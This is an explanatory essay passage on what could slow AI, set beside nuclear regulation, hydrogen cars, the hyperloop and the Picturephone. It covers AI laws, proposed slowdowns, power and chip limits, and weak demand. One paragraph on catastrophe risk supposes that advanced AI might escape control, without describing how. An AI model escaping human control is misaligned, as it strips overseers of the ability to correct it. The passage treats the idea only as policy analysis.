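Some laws restrict who may build an AI model and how, while others restrict what people may do with one. This distinction hardly matters for reactors, because a utility builds a reactor to run it and every new plant is also a test of the design. An AI company can run thousands of experiments and use a model internally without selling it to anyone. Rules on use therefore mainly slow deployment and diffusion. They slow development only indirectly, by reducing the revenue and user feedback that help developers build the next model.

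The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates both AI models and their uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them. A model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies that sell or use AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring or marking exams, have separate duties.

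| Date | Step in the AI Act's timetable |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The European Commission can fine those developers; original date for most high-risk uses |
| August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025; original date for high-risk AI inside regulated products |
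| December 2027 and August 2028 | Later dates for high-risk AI that the Commission proposed in November 2025 |

The Act doesn't require a licence to train a model, and it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. It therefore does little about the dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

No American federal law requires a licence to train AI models either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. This definition already excludes some of the models the law was written for, because some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained with fewer operations. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In December 2025 President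 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

Other state laws limit how AI is used. Illinois, for example, has banned AI systems from providing psychotherapy since August 2025. Older professional licensing rules have a similar effect, because in most places only a licensed person may prescribe a drug or sign an audit, however good the software is. Such rules could delay the use of AI in medicine and accounting for many years, but developers can still build models that can do the work.

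American export controls are the strictest rules on building AI, but they apply only to foreigners. Since October 2022 companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The government has repeatedly changed the limits, and in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from producing the best open models. Those models are some months behind the leading American ones, and the controls may have widened that gap.

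None of these laws is a binding barrier to advanced AI today. A licensing system for training might become one, partly because delay would quickly make a model outdated. An AI developer could use its chips for other work while it waited, so its capital would not sit idle as a utility's would. But after a year's wait, rivals outside the system might be selling an equally good model for a small fraction of the price.

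### Proposals to slow or ban development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. The letter left open when to slow development. Developing the tools first is sensible, since no government could trust a rival's promise to slow down without some way to check it.

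Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and set out a plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

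Nuclear power provides some support for Sacks's objection. The Institute for Progress reports that many manufacturers don't make nuclear-grade parts because the paperwork is so demanding, which leaves fewer suppliers and raises prices. An AI law with heavy paperwork could also favour companies that can afford large legal departments. But Amodei's waiting period would apply to developers with much stronger models than before, and these are mostly the established companies. The objection is therefore weaker against the waiting period than against the paperwork.

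Limiting speed also has theoretical support. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that decides how far to scale up a technology that may prove dangerous. People learn about the danger both by scaling up, which they can't undo, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The company may care less than the public about harm, and it may know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on the speed of scaling, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, gives the public the best worst-case result. The cap restrains a company that wants to go faster, but still lets it slow down if it sees a warning sign, which benefits the public. However, the model assumes a single company and a regulator who can see how far it has scaled and enforce the limit. With several companies in several countries, a regulator probably couldn't do either.

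Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the ban would cover systems already in use. Any ban on a capability is hard to word, because lawmakers have to describe the dangerous system before it exists. A broad description outlaws useful products, but developers can design around a narrow one. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

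On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" of principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. Countries can agree on principles more easily than on binding limits, but principles alone would not stop a developer from training an AI system.

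Rivals have struggled to agree on binding limits. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one explanation in Hatz's review is that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to make the American lead permanent. By the same account, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China might likewise see a pause in AI development in 2027 as a way to make the American lead permanent, particularly if American chip controls stayed in place.

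### When one system is enough

Nuclear regulation could succeed without stopping every reactor. Two plants produce about twice as much waste as one and carry about twice the risk of an accident, so building half as many roughly halves the danger. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different, because a single powerful system might threaten the whole world. If so, rules as effective as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

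How inadequate depends on how dangerous each system is. If each of $n$ projects independently has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, reducing the number of projects from ten to one cuts the risk from 9.6% to 1%, so partial restriction works almost as well as it does for reactors. If $p$ is 90%, the same reduction only cuts the risk from near certainty to 90%. People who think that any sufficiently advanced AI would probably escape control therefore have good reason to want a worldwide ban, while those who think each project is fairly safe can reasonably accept partial restriction.

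Slowing only the leading projects also delays a dangerous system by a limited time. If the leaders wait $d$ months and the nearest developer outside the rules is $g$ months behind, the delay is the smaller of $d$ and $g$. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would be shorter than a lead of six or seven months. But it would apply again each time a much stronger model appeared, and two or three waits would use up the lead, unless the followers also slowed down because they learn from the leaders' models.

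## Missing infrastructure: hydrogen cars, hyperloop and AI

A hydrogen car is little use to someone who can't refuel it, and a hydrogen station loses money until enough drivers come to it. Drivers and station owners may each wait for the other, even if both would be better off once everyone had switched to hydrogen. The hyperloop had a harder version of this problem, because nobody could use any of it until someone had paid for the whole line. AI reached its users over networks they already had, but its developers are now short of electricity, chips and places to build.

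### Critical mass

The critical mass of a network is the size it must reach before it can sustain itself. Suppose a region has 1,000,000 drivers who would buy a hydrogen car if they could refuel it anywhere. They differ in how many stations they insist on, so with $s$ stations the number who buy is

$$N(s) = 1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 400^2}$$

No drivers buy a hydrogen car when there are no stations, and half of them do when there are 400. The first few stations attract hardly any buyers because most drivers still live far from one.

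Suppose also that a station needs 1,000 cars to cover its costs, so owners open or close stations until there are $N/1{,}000$. This ratio comes from the California Fuel Cell Partnership's *CaFCP Vision 2030* (2018), a plan by companies and public agencies for 1,000 stations serving a million cars. The figure of 400 is invented. In each round, drivers respond to the number of stations, then owners respond to the number of drivers.

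| Stations at the start | After one round | After two | After three | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| 250 | 281 | 330 | 405 | 800 |

The network stays the same size only if $s = N(s)/1{,}000$. That happens at zero, and also where

$$s^2 - 1{,}000s + 160{,}000 = 0$$

which gives 200 and 800. Zero and 800 are stable, since a network slightly off either number drifts back to it. The critical mass is 200. Below it the network dies, and above it the network grows to 800 without further help. So a government could pay for a little over 200 stations and then stop.

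This works only if enough people want the car. If expensive fuel cuts the number of willing drivers to 700,000, the equation has no solution, and the network shrinks to nothing whatever its starting size. If a government built 800 stations and then ended its support, the number would fall to 560, then 464, then 401, and eventually to zero. An empty network therefore does not prove that a lack of stations was the binding barrier.

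### Hydrogen cars

A hydrogen car makes its own electricity in a fuel cell, which combines hydrogen with oxygen from the air. It takes about five minutes to refuel and emits only water. Japan and California set ambitious targets for hydrogen cars. California aimed to have 100 hydrogen stations by 2020 and 200 by 2025, according to the California Fuel Cell Partnership's *Hydrogen Stations*. The partnership itself planned for 1,000 by 2030, but its plan depended on favourable market conditions and state policies. Japan's government wanted 40,000 hydrogen vehicles by 2020, 200,000 by 2025 and 800,000 by 2030, according to the International Partnership for Hydrogen and Fuel Cells in the Economy's *Summary Country Update October 2023* (2023).

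| | Target | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| Stations in California | 200 by 2025 | 52 open in February 2026 |
| Hydrogen cars in California | Up to 1,000,000 by 2030 (the partnership's plan) | 14,128 in April 2025 |
| Stations in Japan | 320 | 149 in February 2026 |
| Hydrogen vehicles in Japan | 200,000 by 2025 | 8,991 in 2025 |

The California station count comes from the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership, an industry body. Autofile's *Japan FCEV sales bomb* (2026) reports that sales of hydrogen cars in Japan fell by 83% between 2021 and 2025, to 431, and that the country has about 10% fewer hydrogen stations than five years ago.

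California's network of hydrogen stations began to shrink in 2024. Shell closed seven stations and cancelled all 50 it had planned, according to the *Joint Agency Staff Report on Assembly Bill 126* (Dwedari and Acharya, 2025). San Francisco was left with 223 hydrogen cars and nowhere to refuel them. The next year the number of hydrogen cars in the state fell for the first time. When the state offered $10 million for new stations in San Francisco and Sacramento, nobody applied. The California Air Resources Board's *2025 Annual Evaluation of Fuel Cell Electric Vehicle Deployment* (2025) describes a "persistent cycle" of few stations, few cars, expensive hydrogen and little investment.

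The regional figures fit the model badly, though. Greater Los Angeles had enough working stations for about 33,000 cars but had only 9,065, and it lost 318 in a year. The Sacramento area had lost two of its three stations and could properly fuel fewer than half of its 1,251 cars, yet it gained 216. If the number of stations had been the main obstacle, these changes should have gone the other way. The numbers are small and cover only one year, and California's stations were available only about 63% of the time, so drivers couldn't count on finding a station working. Still, something besides the number of stations was putting drivers off.

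Hydrogen cars probably stalled because of the price of the fuel. Hydrogen in California cost $14.95 a kilogram in the spring of 2022 and $35.47 three years later, which Dwedari and Acharya equate to $14.40 for a gallon of petrol. A typical car uses about 0.7 kilograms a day, so a year's fuel would cost around $9,000 at the 2025 price. Toyota gave buyers up to $15,000 of free hydrogen, which would run out in twenty months.

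The high price of hydrogen and the shortage of drivers made each other worse. California had about 280 cars for each open station instead of the planned 1,000, so each station had to recover its running costs from fewer customers. Station developers also blame inflation and a fall in the value of the credits that California awards for clean fuel, neither of which more drivers would have fixed.

South Korea's government has spent about $20 per person on hydrogen stations, compared with less than $8 in California and Japan. The country has 215 stations and 36,033 hydrogen cars, the largest fleet in the world, but only about one in 700 of its vehicles runs on hydrogen.

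Hydrogen has done better where one owner controls both the vehicles and the fuel. China had 9,798 hydrogen vehicles in 2024, of which only 509 were passenger cars and most of the rest were buses and trucks. A bus company that builds a station at its own depot knows how many buses will use it, so it can introduce the buses and the station together.

Battery cars avoided most of the problem because many owners could charge them at home. In the model, suppose 10% of drivers would buy a car with no public stations at all:

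$$N(s) = 100{,}000 + 900{,}000 \times \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 400^2}$$

The network then ends up at about 830 stations even if it starts with none, because the first 100,000 drivers give someone a reason to build the first hundred. People bought about 17 million electric cars worldwide in 2024, including plug-in hybrids. Home charging was one reason. Another was that a battery car goes about three times as far as a hydrogen car on the same amount of electricity, if the hydrogen comes from splitting water. So hydrogen cars might have lost to battery cars even with a complete set of stations.

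### The hyperloop

In August 2013 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, proposed a system that would carry passengers between Los Angeles and San Francisco in 35 minutes. His *Hyperloop Alpha* (2013) describes capsules for 28 people that would float on a cushion of air inside a steel tube. Pumps would remove nearly all the air from the tube so that the capsules could go at more than 1,100 kilometres an hour. Musk said the first passengers might travel in seven to ten years, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk unveils 'Hyperloop' transport concept* (2013).

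Musk estimated the total cost at under $6 billion, less than a tenth of the estimate for California's planned high-speed railway. The capsules accounted for only $54 million, and nearly all the rest was for the tube, its pylons, tunnels, stations and land. A hydrogen company can open one station and see how it does before opening another, but a tube built only halfway to San Francisco would carry no passengers. Investors would have had to pay for the whole line and wait years, while interest accrued, before it earned any fares.

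The promised hyperloop fare was $20 plus operating costs. The $20 came from spreading $6 billion over 20 years, or $300 million a year, and dividing it among 14.8 million one-way trips a year. This left out interest and assumed that construction would cost $17 million a mile, when the high-speed railway was expected to cost $63 million to $65 million. *Hyperloop Commercial Feasibility Analysis*, a study for NASA by Taylor, Hyde and Barr (2016), found several omissions in the plan. The route stopped short of both city centres, and a tunnel under San Francisco Bay alone might have cost more than the entire proposed line. The plan also had no depot for maintaining the capsules. The study concluded that a $20 fare could not repay the cost of construction.

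Later estimates were much higher. Leaked documents from Hyperloop One, the best-funded company in the field, put the cost of a 107-mile Bay Area route at $84 million to $121 million a mile, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's 700mph hyperloop train to cost billions more than expected*. At that rate, Musk's 355-mile line would cost $30 billion to $43 billion, and the same calculation gives a fare of about $100 to $145 before interest and operating costs. These figures may be too high for the whole line, because the Bay Area is an expensive place to build. Musk's paper gave the price of a return flight as $158, or $79 each way. Taylor and colleagues estimated that the hyperloop would be about 45 minutes faster than flying.

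The cost of the tube was an obstacle to development as well as deployment. Hyperloop One built a 500-metre test track in Nevada, where a capsule carrying two people reached 175 kilometres an hour in 2020, as Smil recounts in *The Hyperloop* (2025). A longer track was the only way to go much faster. If a capsule speeds up and slows down at acceleration $a$ and has to stop within a distance $L$, its top speed is

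$$v = \sqrt{aL}$$

If a pod speeds up and brakes at half the acceleration of gravity, which is already a hard push, it can reach about 178 kilometres an hour on a 500-metre track. Reaching 1,200 would take about 23 kilometres of tube, which would have cost around $240 million at Musk's price and over $1 billion at Hyperloop One's own. The company raised only a little more than $450 million in its whole existence, so at its own price it could never afford to test its product at full speed.

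Hyperloop One dropped its plans to carry passengers in 2022 to concentrate on cargo. It never won a contract to build a working line and shut down at the end of 2023 (McBride, 2023, *Once buzzy startup Hyperloop One to shutter*). Musk's own test track had already been demolished.

Hyperloop had a similar weakness in carrying cargo. Taylor and colleagues point out that air-freight companies collect parcels from many cities, sort them at a hub and send them on to many others. An airline can add a city to its network by landing a plane there, while a hyperloop company would have to build another tube.

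Infrastructure was therefore a real barrier to the hyperloop, but probably not the decisive one. Even with a finished tube, an operator would still have had to prove that passengers could get out in an emergency, and to win customers from airlines that were nearly as quick. Smil traces the idea back more than 200 years. In 1825 a company sought £20 million to build a vacuum tube from London to Edinburgh, and promised a journey of five minutes. The railways that prospered instead could open one short line at a time and charge for its use.

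### AI's users already had the infrastructure

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that two months later it had 100 million users. Those people needed only a phone or computer and an internet connection, which they had already bought for other reasons. A chatbot is also useful to someone even if nobody else has one, so in the model's terms AI had no critical mass to reach.

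Supplying AI takes a lot of new construction, but developers can build in stages, which makes AI infrastructure more like battery chargers than a hyperloop. A data centre starts earning money when it opens, even if the company never builds another.

### Electricity and the wait for it

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 it projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is growth of nearly 16% a year, and that AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. The increase is equal to 59 gigawatts of continuous demand, about the output of 60 large nuclear reactors.

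The world can generate that much electricity, and data centres would still use only about 3% of the global total in 2030. The difficulty is that developers want a lot of power soon, in a few places. According to the IEA, growth is limited by delays in grid connections and by shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory. It adds that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support.

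A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but connecting it to the grid often takes longer. The utility first has to study whether its lines can carry the load. If they can't, it must build new ones, which takes four to eight years in most rich countries, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). In 2024 Dominion Energy, the utility for most of Northern Virginia, told developers of large data centres that they might wait up to seven years for a connection. Buyers in 2025 also waited more than two years for large transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the site.

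The queues overstate the shortage, though. By late 2025 the Texas grid operator had received requests from large new customers for more than 200 gigawatts, well over twice the highest demand it had ever met. Developers often apply in several places for one data centre and build where they are connected first. Many of the requested projects will never be built, and some "cancelled" data centres are only applications a company no longer needs.

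### Towns that say no

Local opposition to data centres has become a more serious obstacle in 2026. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that on 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and in all but one they backed restrictions or bans. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some towns there banned all data centres, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, counts six similar votes earlier in the year and three still to come.

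States have moved more slowly. In July New York became the first to impose a moratorium on large projects, halting new data centres of 50 megawatts or more for one year, according to The Next Web's *New York freezes new data centres for a year*. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium too, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town whose mill had closed. By then at least a dozen states had considered similar measures but made little progress, Fortune (2026) reported.

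The November elections may change that. Texas matters most because developers want to build so much there. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Analysts told CBS News that Democratic victories in several states would probably slow construction (*Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, 2026).

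Residents understandably object to data centers because they live with the noise and fear higher electricity bills, while most of the people who use the AI live elsewhere. If one town refuses a project, the developer usually takes it to another. Refusals could slow the whole industry only if they spread to most places with spare power, and so far they haven't.

The moratoria also restrict growth much more than the kind of training that developers do now. Existing data centres can keep operating as before. The 32,000 H100 chips that could train most of this year's Claude models within three months would draw roughly 54 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. That is barely enough to fall under New York's moratorium, and newer chips would do the same work with less power.

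### Ways round the grid

Builders who don't want to wait for a grid connection can generate their own electricity. In 2024 Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, and ran many of them on gas turbines brought in on trailers. Environmental lawyers later counted 35 turbines on the site. The county eventually issued a permit for 15, despite objections from neighbours worried about the fumes.

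On-site power usually costs more than power from the grid, but the difference hardly matters to an AI company, which would lose far more money by leaving its chips idle for a year. An H100 chip rents for about $2 an hour. It draws about 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, which costs 14 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of computing by about 7%.

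Turbines are scarce as well. By the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of the three companies that make most of the large ones, had sold nearly all it could produce through 2028. Some developers have turned to smaller engines and fuel cells, which are less efficient but arrive sooner.

Another way is to use the grid when other customers don't need it. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons of the year, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their yearly use by 0.25%, at times when the grid is most strained. That exceeds the IEA's projected increase for the whole world. They didn't check whether local power lines could carry the load, so the true figure is probably lower, but even half of it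 would be a lot. A data centre could make these cuts more easily than a hospital, because it can pause a training run for an afternoon.

AI companies can also pay for both sides of a market, like the bus company with its own hydrogen depot. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which gave the owner a reason to restart it. No individual driver could offer a hydrogen supplier a contract like that.

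### Chips and memory

An AI chip is of little use without memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. Manufacturers stack memory chips and mount the stacks beside the processor on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors and does most of this packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the memory. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026.

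New factories take two or three years to build and cost many billions of dollars. Memory makers are wary of building too many because they lost a lot of money in 2023, when demand for ordinary memory collapsed. This is another two-sided problem, and large customers again deal with it by promising to buy the output in advance. If those customers ran short of money, as OpenAI might, their promises would be less reliable and the factories might be built later.

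The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan is a more dangerous weakness than any of these shortages. A war or blockade there could suddenly cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips, and factories elsewhere would need years to replace it. Installed chips would keep working, but AI developers would have to rely on them for much longer than planned.

### A limit on size or a limit on speed?

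In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run feasible in 2030, considering four limits separately.

| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations |
| Chip production | $9 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Training data | $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Time that signals take to pass through the system | $3 \times 10^{31}$ |

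The first requirement is electricity. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, on chips and equipment drawing 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times as large would need 135 gigawatts if nothing else changed. Sevilla and colleagues expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double their output, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to nearly 6 gigawatts. They thought developers could get that much power, especially by spreading a run over several sites.

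The central estimates have wide ranges and predate this year's ballot measures, but they leave plenty of room for larger training runs. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations is 2,000 times as large as one of $10^{26}$. Even if training runs grew fourfold every year from $10^{26}$, they would reach only about $2.6 \times 10^{28}$ by the end of 2030. Electricity is unlikely to stop anyone from training a much larger model this decade, unless opposition becomes far stronger.

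The shortage affects total computing more than the size of any one training run. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and every new use competes with the others. To see how much this could slow progress, let AI's electricity supply grow by a factor of $p$ each year, the computing obtained from each unit of electricity by $e$, and the efficiency of algorithms by $a$. The available computing, measured by what it can achieve, then grows by $p \times e \times a$. Epoch AI has estimated $e$ at about 1.4. Suppose $p$ is 1.25.

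| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to a hundredfold increase, with growing power | With no new power |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 times | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| None | 8.2 | 13.7 |

A complete freeze on new power would make little difference while algorithms improve quickly, since developers could replace old chips with better ones on the same sites. It would matter much more if algorithms stopped improving. The table understates the effect of a freeze, because researchers would also have less computing power for experiments. Even so, these limits seem to cap the rate of progress rather than stop it.

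A laboratory could build advanced AI several years before there are enough chips and power stations for most employers to use it. Nobody knows how much computing an advanced AI will need to do one person's job. If it needs one H100, the AI chips installed today, equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, could do the jobs of 20 million people at a time. Running day and night, they could do the work of about 84 million people with 40-hour weeks, or around 2% of the world's workers. A more efficient system could do more work with the same chips, and the number of chips is growing.

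## Too little demand: the Picturephone and AI

A technology can work, be legal and have the infrastructure it needs, and still fail because people already own something that does the job nearly as well. This happened to the Picturephone, the video telephone AT&T began selling in 1970. AI has far more users than the Picturephone ever had, but most of them use it lightly, so they may not want it enough to pay for its further development.

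### The substitute test

Demand depends on a comparison. Let $V_N$ be what a new technology is worth to a buyer, and $V_S$ what the best existing substitute is worth, after paying for it. Let $P$ be the price of the new technology and $T$ the cost of the trouble of changing, such as learning a new system and rearranging work around it. The buyer adopts the technology when

$$V_N - V_S > P + T$$

Forecasters often leave out $V_S$, in effect comparing the technology with nothing. Suppose a ten-minute talk with a supplier in another city is worth $100 to a manager by telephone and $103 with a picture. Because the manager already has a telephone, the picture adds only $3. A forecaster who compared the video call with no conversation at all would count the full $103 and consider the call a bargain at $50.

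Surveys can lead to the same mistake, because people can say they would like to see the person they are calling without giving anything up. According to Noll's *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), people responded favourably to the Picturephone but did not want to use it themselves.

The substitute can also improve while the new product is in development. Long-distance telephone calls became cheaper as AT&T developed the Picturephone, so a forecaster in the 1950s had to predict what both telephone calls and video calls would be like in 1970.

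### AT&T's Picturephone

In April 1964 AT&T showed the Picturephone at the World's Fair in New York, where visitors could sit in a booth and talk to someone at Disneyland in California. The black-and-white picture ran at 30 frames a second (Engadget, *50 years ago today, the public got its first taste of video*, 2014). Flashbak describes people lining up to try it. That summer AT&T opened booths that charged for calls in New York, Chicago and Washington (Scientific American, *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket*, 1964). A three-minute call cost $16, about $170 in today's money.

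Few people paid to use the Picturephone booths. But a caller had to travel to a booth and arrange for the other person to do the same, so the low use didn't show whether people would want a set on their own desk.

AT&T launched a desk version of the Picturephone in Pittsburgh on 1 July 1970, the day after the mayor made the inaugural call to the head of the aluminium company Alcoa. Eight companies signed up. Each set cost $150 to install and $160 a month, which included 30 minutes of calls, and each extra minute cost 25 cents, according to TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020). AT&T had meant to start in New York at the same time, but the city's telephone network could not support the service.

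Digital Trends reports that AT&T predicted video would replace the ordinary telephone during the 1970s and expected to sell a million sets by 1980. The service peaked at 453 subscribers in early 1973, according to the website Museum of the Fallen, which also says AT&T spent more than $500 million. That would be over $1.1 million per subscriber. The spending figure is uncertain, though Carnegie Mellon University also says it was hundreds of millions. A new chief executive took over in the early 1970s, and AT&T soon dropped the service.

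The historian Kenneth Lipartito argues in *Picturephone and the information age* (2003) that the Picturephone came from AT&T's need for growth and a popular vision of the future, not from anything customers had asked for. AT&T was running out of new customers because nearly every American home already had a telephone. As *The Genesis of the Picturephone* summarises his argument, the company wanted a second communications revolution as large as the first. Many people in the 1960s also expected an age of multimedia communication, and the crowds at the World's Fair seemed to confirm it.

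Lipartito's account explains why AT&T kept going for so long better than it explains why customers stayed away. But the two are connected, because the telephone's success had both left AT&T short of new customers and given every potential Picturephone buyer an excellent substitute, which could reach any of about 120 million other telephones in the country.

Lipartito also resists calling the project a simple failure, because other companies continued to develop the same idea. That is fair as history, but AT&T had paid for the early work and collected none of the later revenue.

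### Being seen, paying and having somebody to call

People usually explain the Picturephone's failure with one of three reasons, which lead to different predictions: users disliked being seen, the device cost too much, or users had hardly anyone to call.

If people disliked being seen, they would avoid video calls even when these were free and everyone had them. Some evidence from the time suggests that people did dislike it. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* notes that one of the Picturephone's main selling points was how easily the user could turn the picture off. Digital Trends adds that customers worried about how they looked on the other person's screen. Yet Alcoa found a use that didn't involve faces, displaying information from a computer, and this didn't sell many sets either.

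Price was probably not the main obstacle, because AT&T had sold only a handful of sets in Pittsburgh by 1972, even though companies there could easily afford the service. At $160 for 30 minutes, a call cost $5.33 a minute, the same as in the booths of 1964. That was a lot for a household, but little for Alcoa if the picture had saved its executives even one flight a month.

The lack of people to call probably mattered more than either, at least for companies. According to Museum of the Fallen, the Pittsburgh service began with 38 sets, so a subscriber could see 37 other people, several of them in the same building. This was a problem of critical mass like that of the hydrogen stations, except that later users needed the early users themselves.

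Having few people to call also raised the price per minute. Someone who talked for 300 minutes a month would have paid $227.50, or 76 cents a minute, a seventh of a light user's rate. AT&T's pricing therefore rewarded heavy use, which was nearly impossible with so few other subscribers.

The Picturephone could have survived these problems if the picture had added a great deal to a telephone call. Early telephones were also expensive and at first connected very few people, but they were a much bigger improvement over letters, telegrams and walking across town than the Picturephone was over the telephone.

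### What the later success of video calls shows

Video calling's small advantage over the telephone was a real obstacle to demand, even though video calls eventually spread. The usual explanation for their spread is that the internet made them nearly free, and cameras in phones and laptops gave people somebody to call. But those changes didn't produce a surge in video calls straight away. In 2014, four years after Apple introduced FaceTime, Engadget still described video calling as "standard but under-utilized". People who could have seen each other for nothing mostly went on using voice or text.

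The pandemic of 2020 was close to an experiment. Between December 2019 and April 2020, the number of daily participants in meetings on Zoom, a video-calling service, rose from about 10 million to 300 million. The price of a video call hardly changed in that time, and most office workers already had a camera. But people could no longer use the substitute, which was meeting in person. In the formula, $V_S$ collapsed while $V_N$ and $P$ stayed roughly the same.

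Use of video meetings stayed high after offices reopened. Zoom's yearly revenue was about $0.6 billion before the pandemic and has remained above $4 billion since 2022. This suggests that the trouble of changing, $T$, had been holding many people back, and that once they had learned to run a meeting by video they saw no reason to stop.

The French experience with videotex, a service that sent pages of text to a home screen over the telephone line, supports this. Noll found that when AT&T offered videotex, people showed little interest in buying the equipment. But the French version, Teletel, was a huge success. *From Information to Communication* stresses that Teletel used only technology that was also available in the countries where videotex had failed, and credits "social inventions" instead, such as handing out the terminals free. A forecaster who had looked only at the American trials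 would have concluded that there was no demand for videotex.

"No demand" is therefore a judgment about one product, at one price, compared with the substitutes available at the time. It was right about the Picturephone's next few years, and an investor who acted on it in 1973 would have saved a lot of money. But it was wrong as a claim about what people want, which became clear only nearly half a century later, during a pandemic.

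### Virtual reality

Meta has spent far more on virtual reality than AT&T spent on the Picturephone. Its headsets show the wearer a three-dimensional scene. In 2021 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hoped that the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds, would reach a billion people within a decade.

Reality Labs, the division responsible, lost about $77 billion between 2021 and 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (Yang, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. It spent about $10 for every dollar of revenue, and some of that revenue came from smart glasses, not headsets. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027.

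Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Meta introduced a headset at $300 in 2024, less than many phones cost. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 that more than half of Meta's headsets were out of use within six months of purchase. People who own a headset but don't use it have already paid the price $P$, so something else must be putting them off. Most of them also own a television and a phone, neither of which covers their eyes, and they can use the phone for two minutes while waiting for a bus.

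Zuckerberg's date is still five years away, so it is too early to say that the metaverse has stalled. A lighter headset could make virtual reality more appealing. For now, though, it seems to face the same weak demand as the Picturephone did in 1973, although the company behind it is much richer.

### How much people use AI, and what they pay

More than a billion people use AI, so demand for it exists, but its strength is harder to measure. The Census Bureau surveys American businesses, and Fortune reported the bureau's latest figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup surveys employees, most recently for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). The consultancy McKinsey asks companies about their results in *The state of AI in 2026*.

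| Measure | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | More than a billion | How often, and for what |
| American businesses that use AI (Census Bureau) | A quarter, and over 60% in computing and publishing | How large each business is and how much it uses AI |
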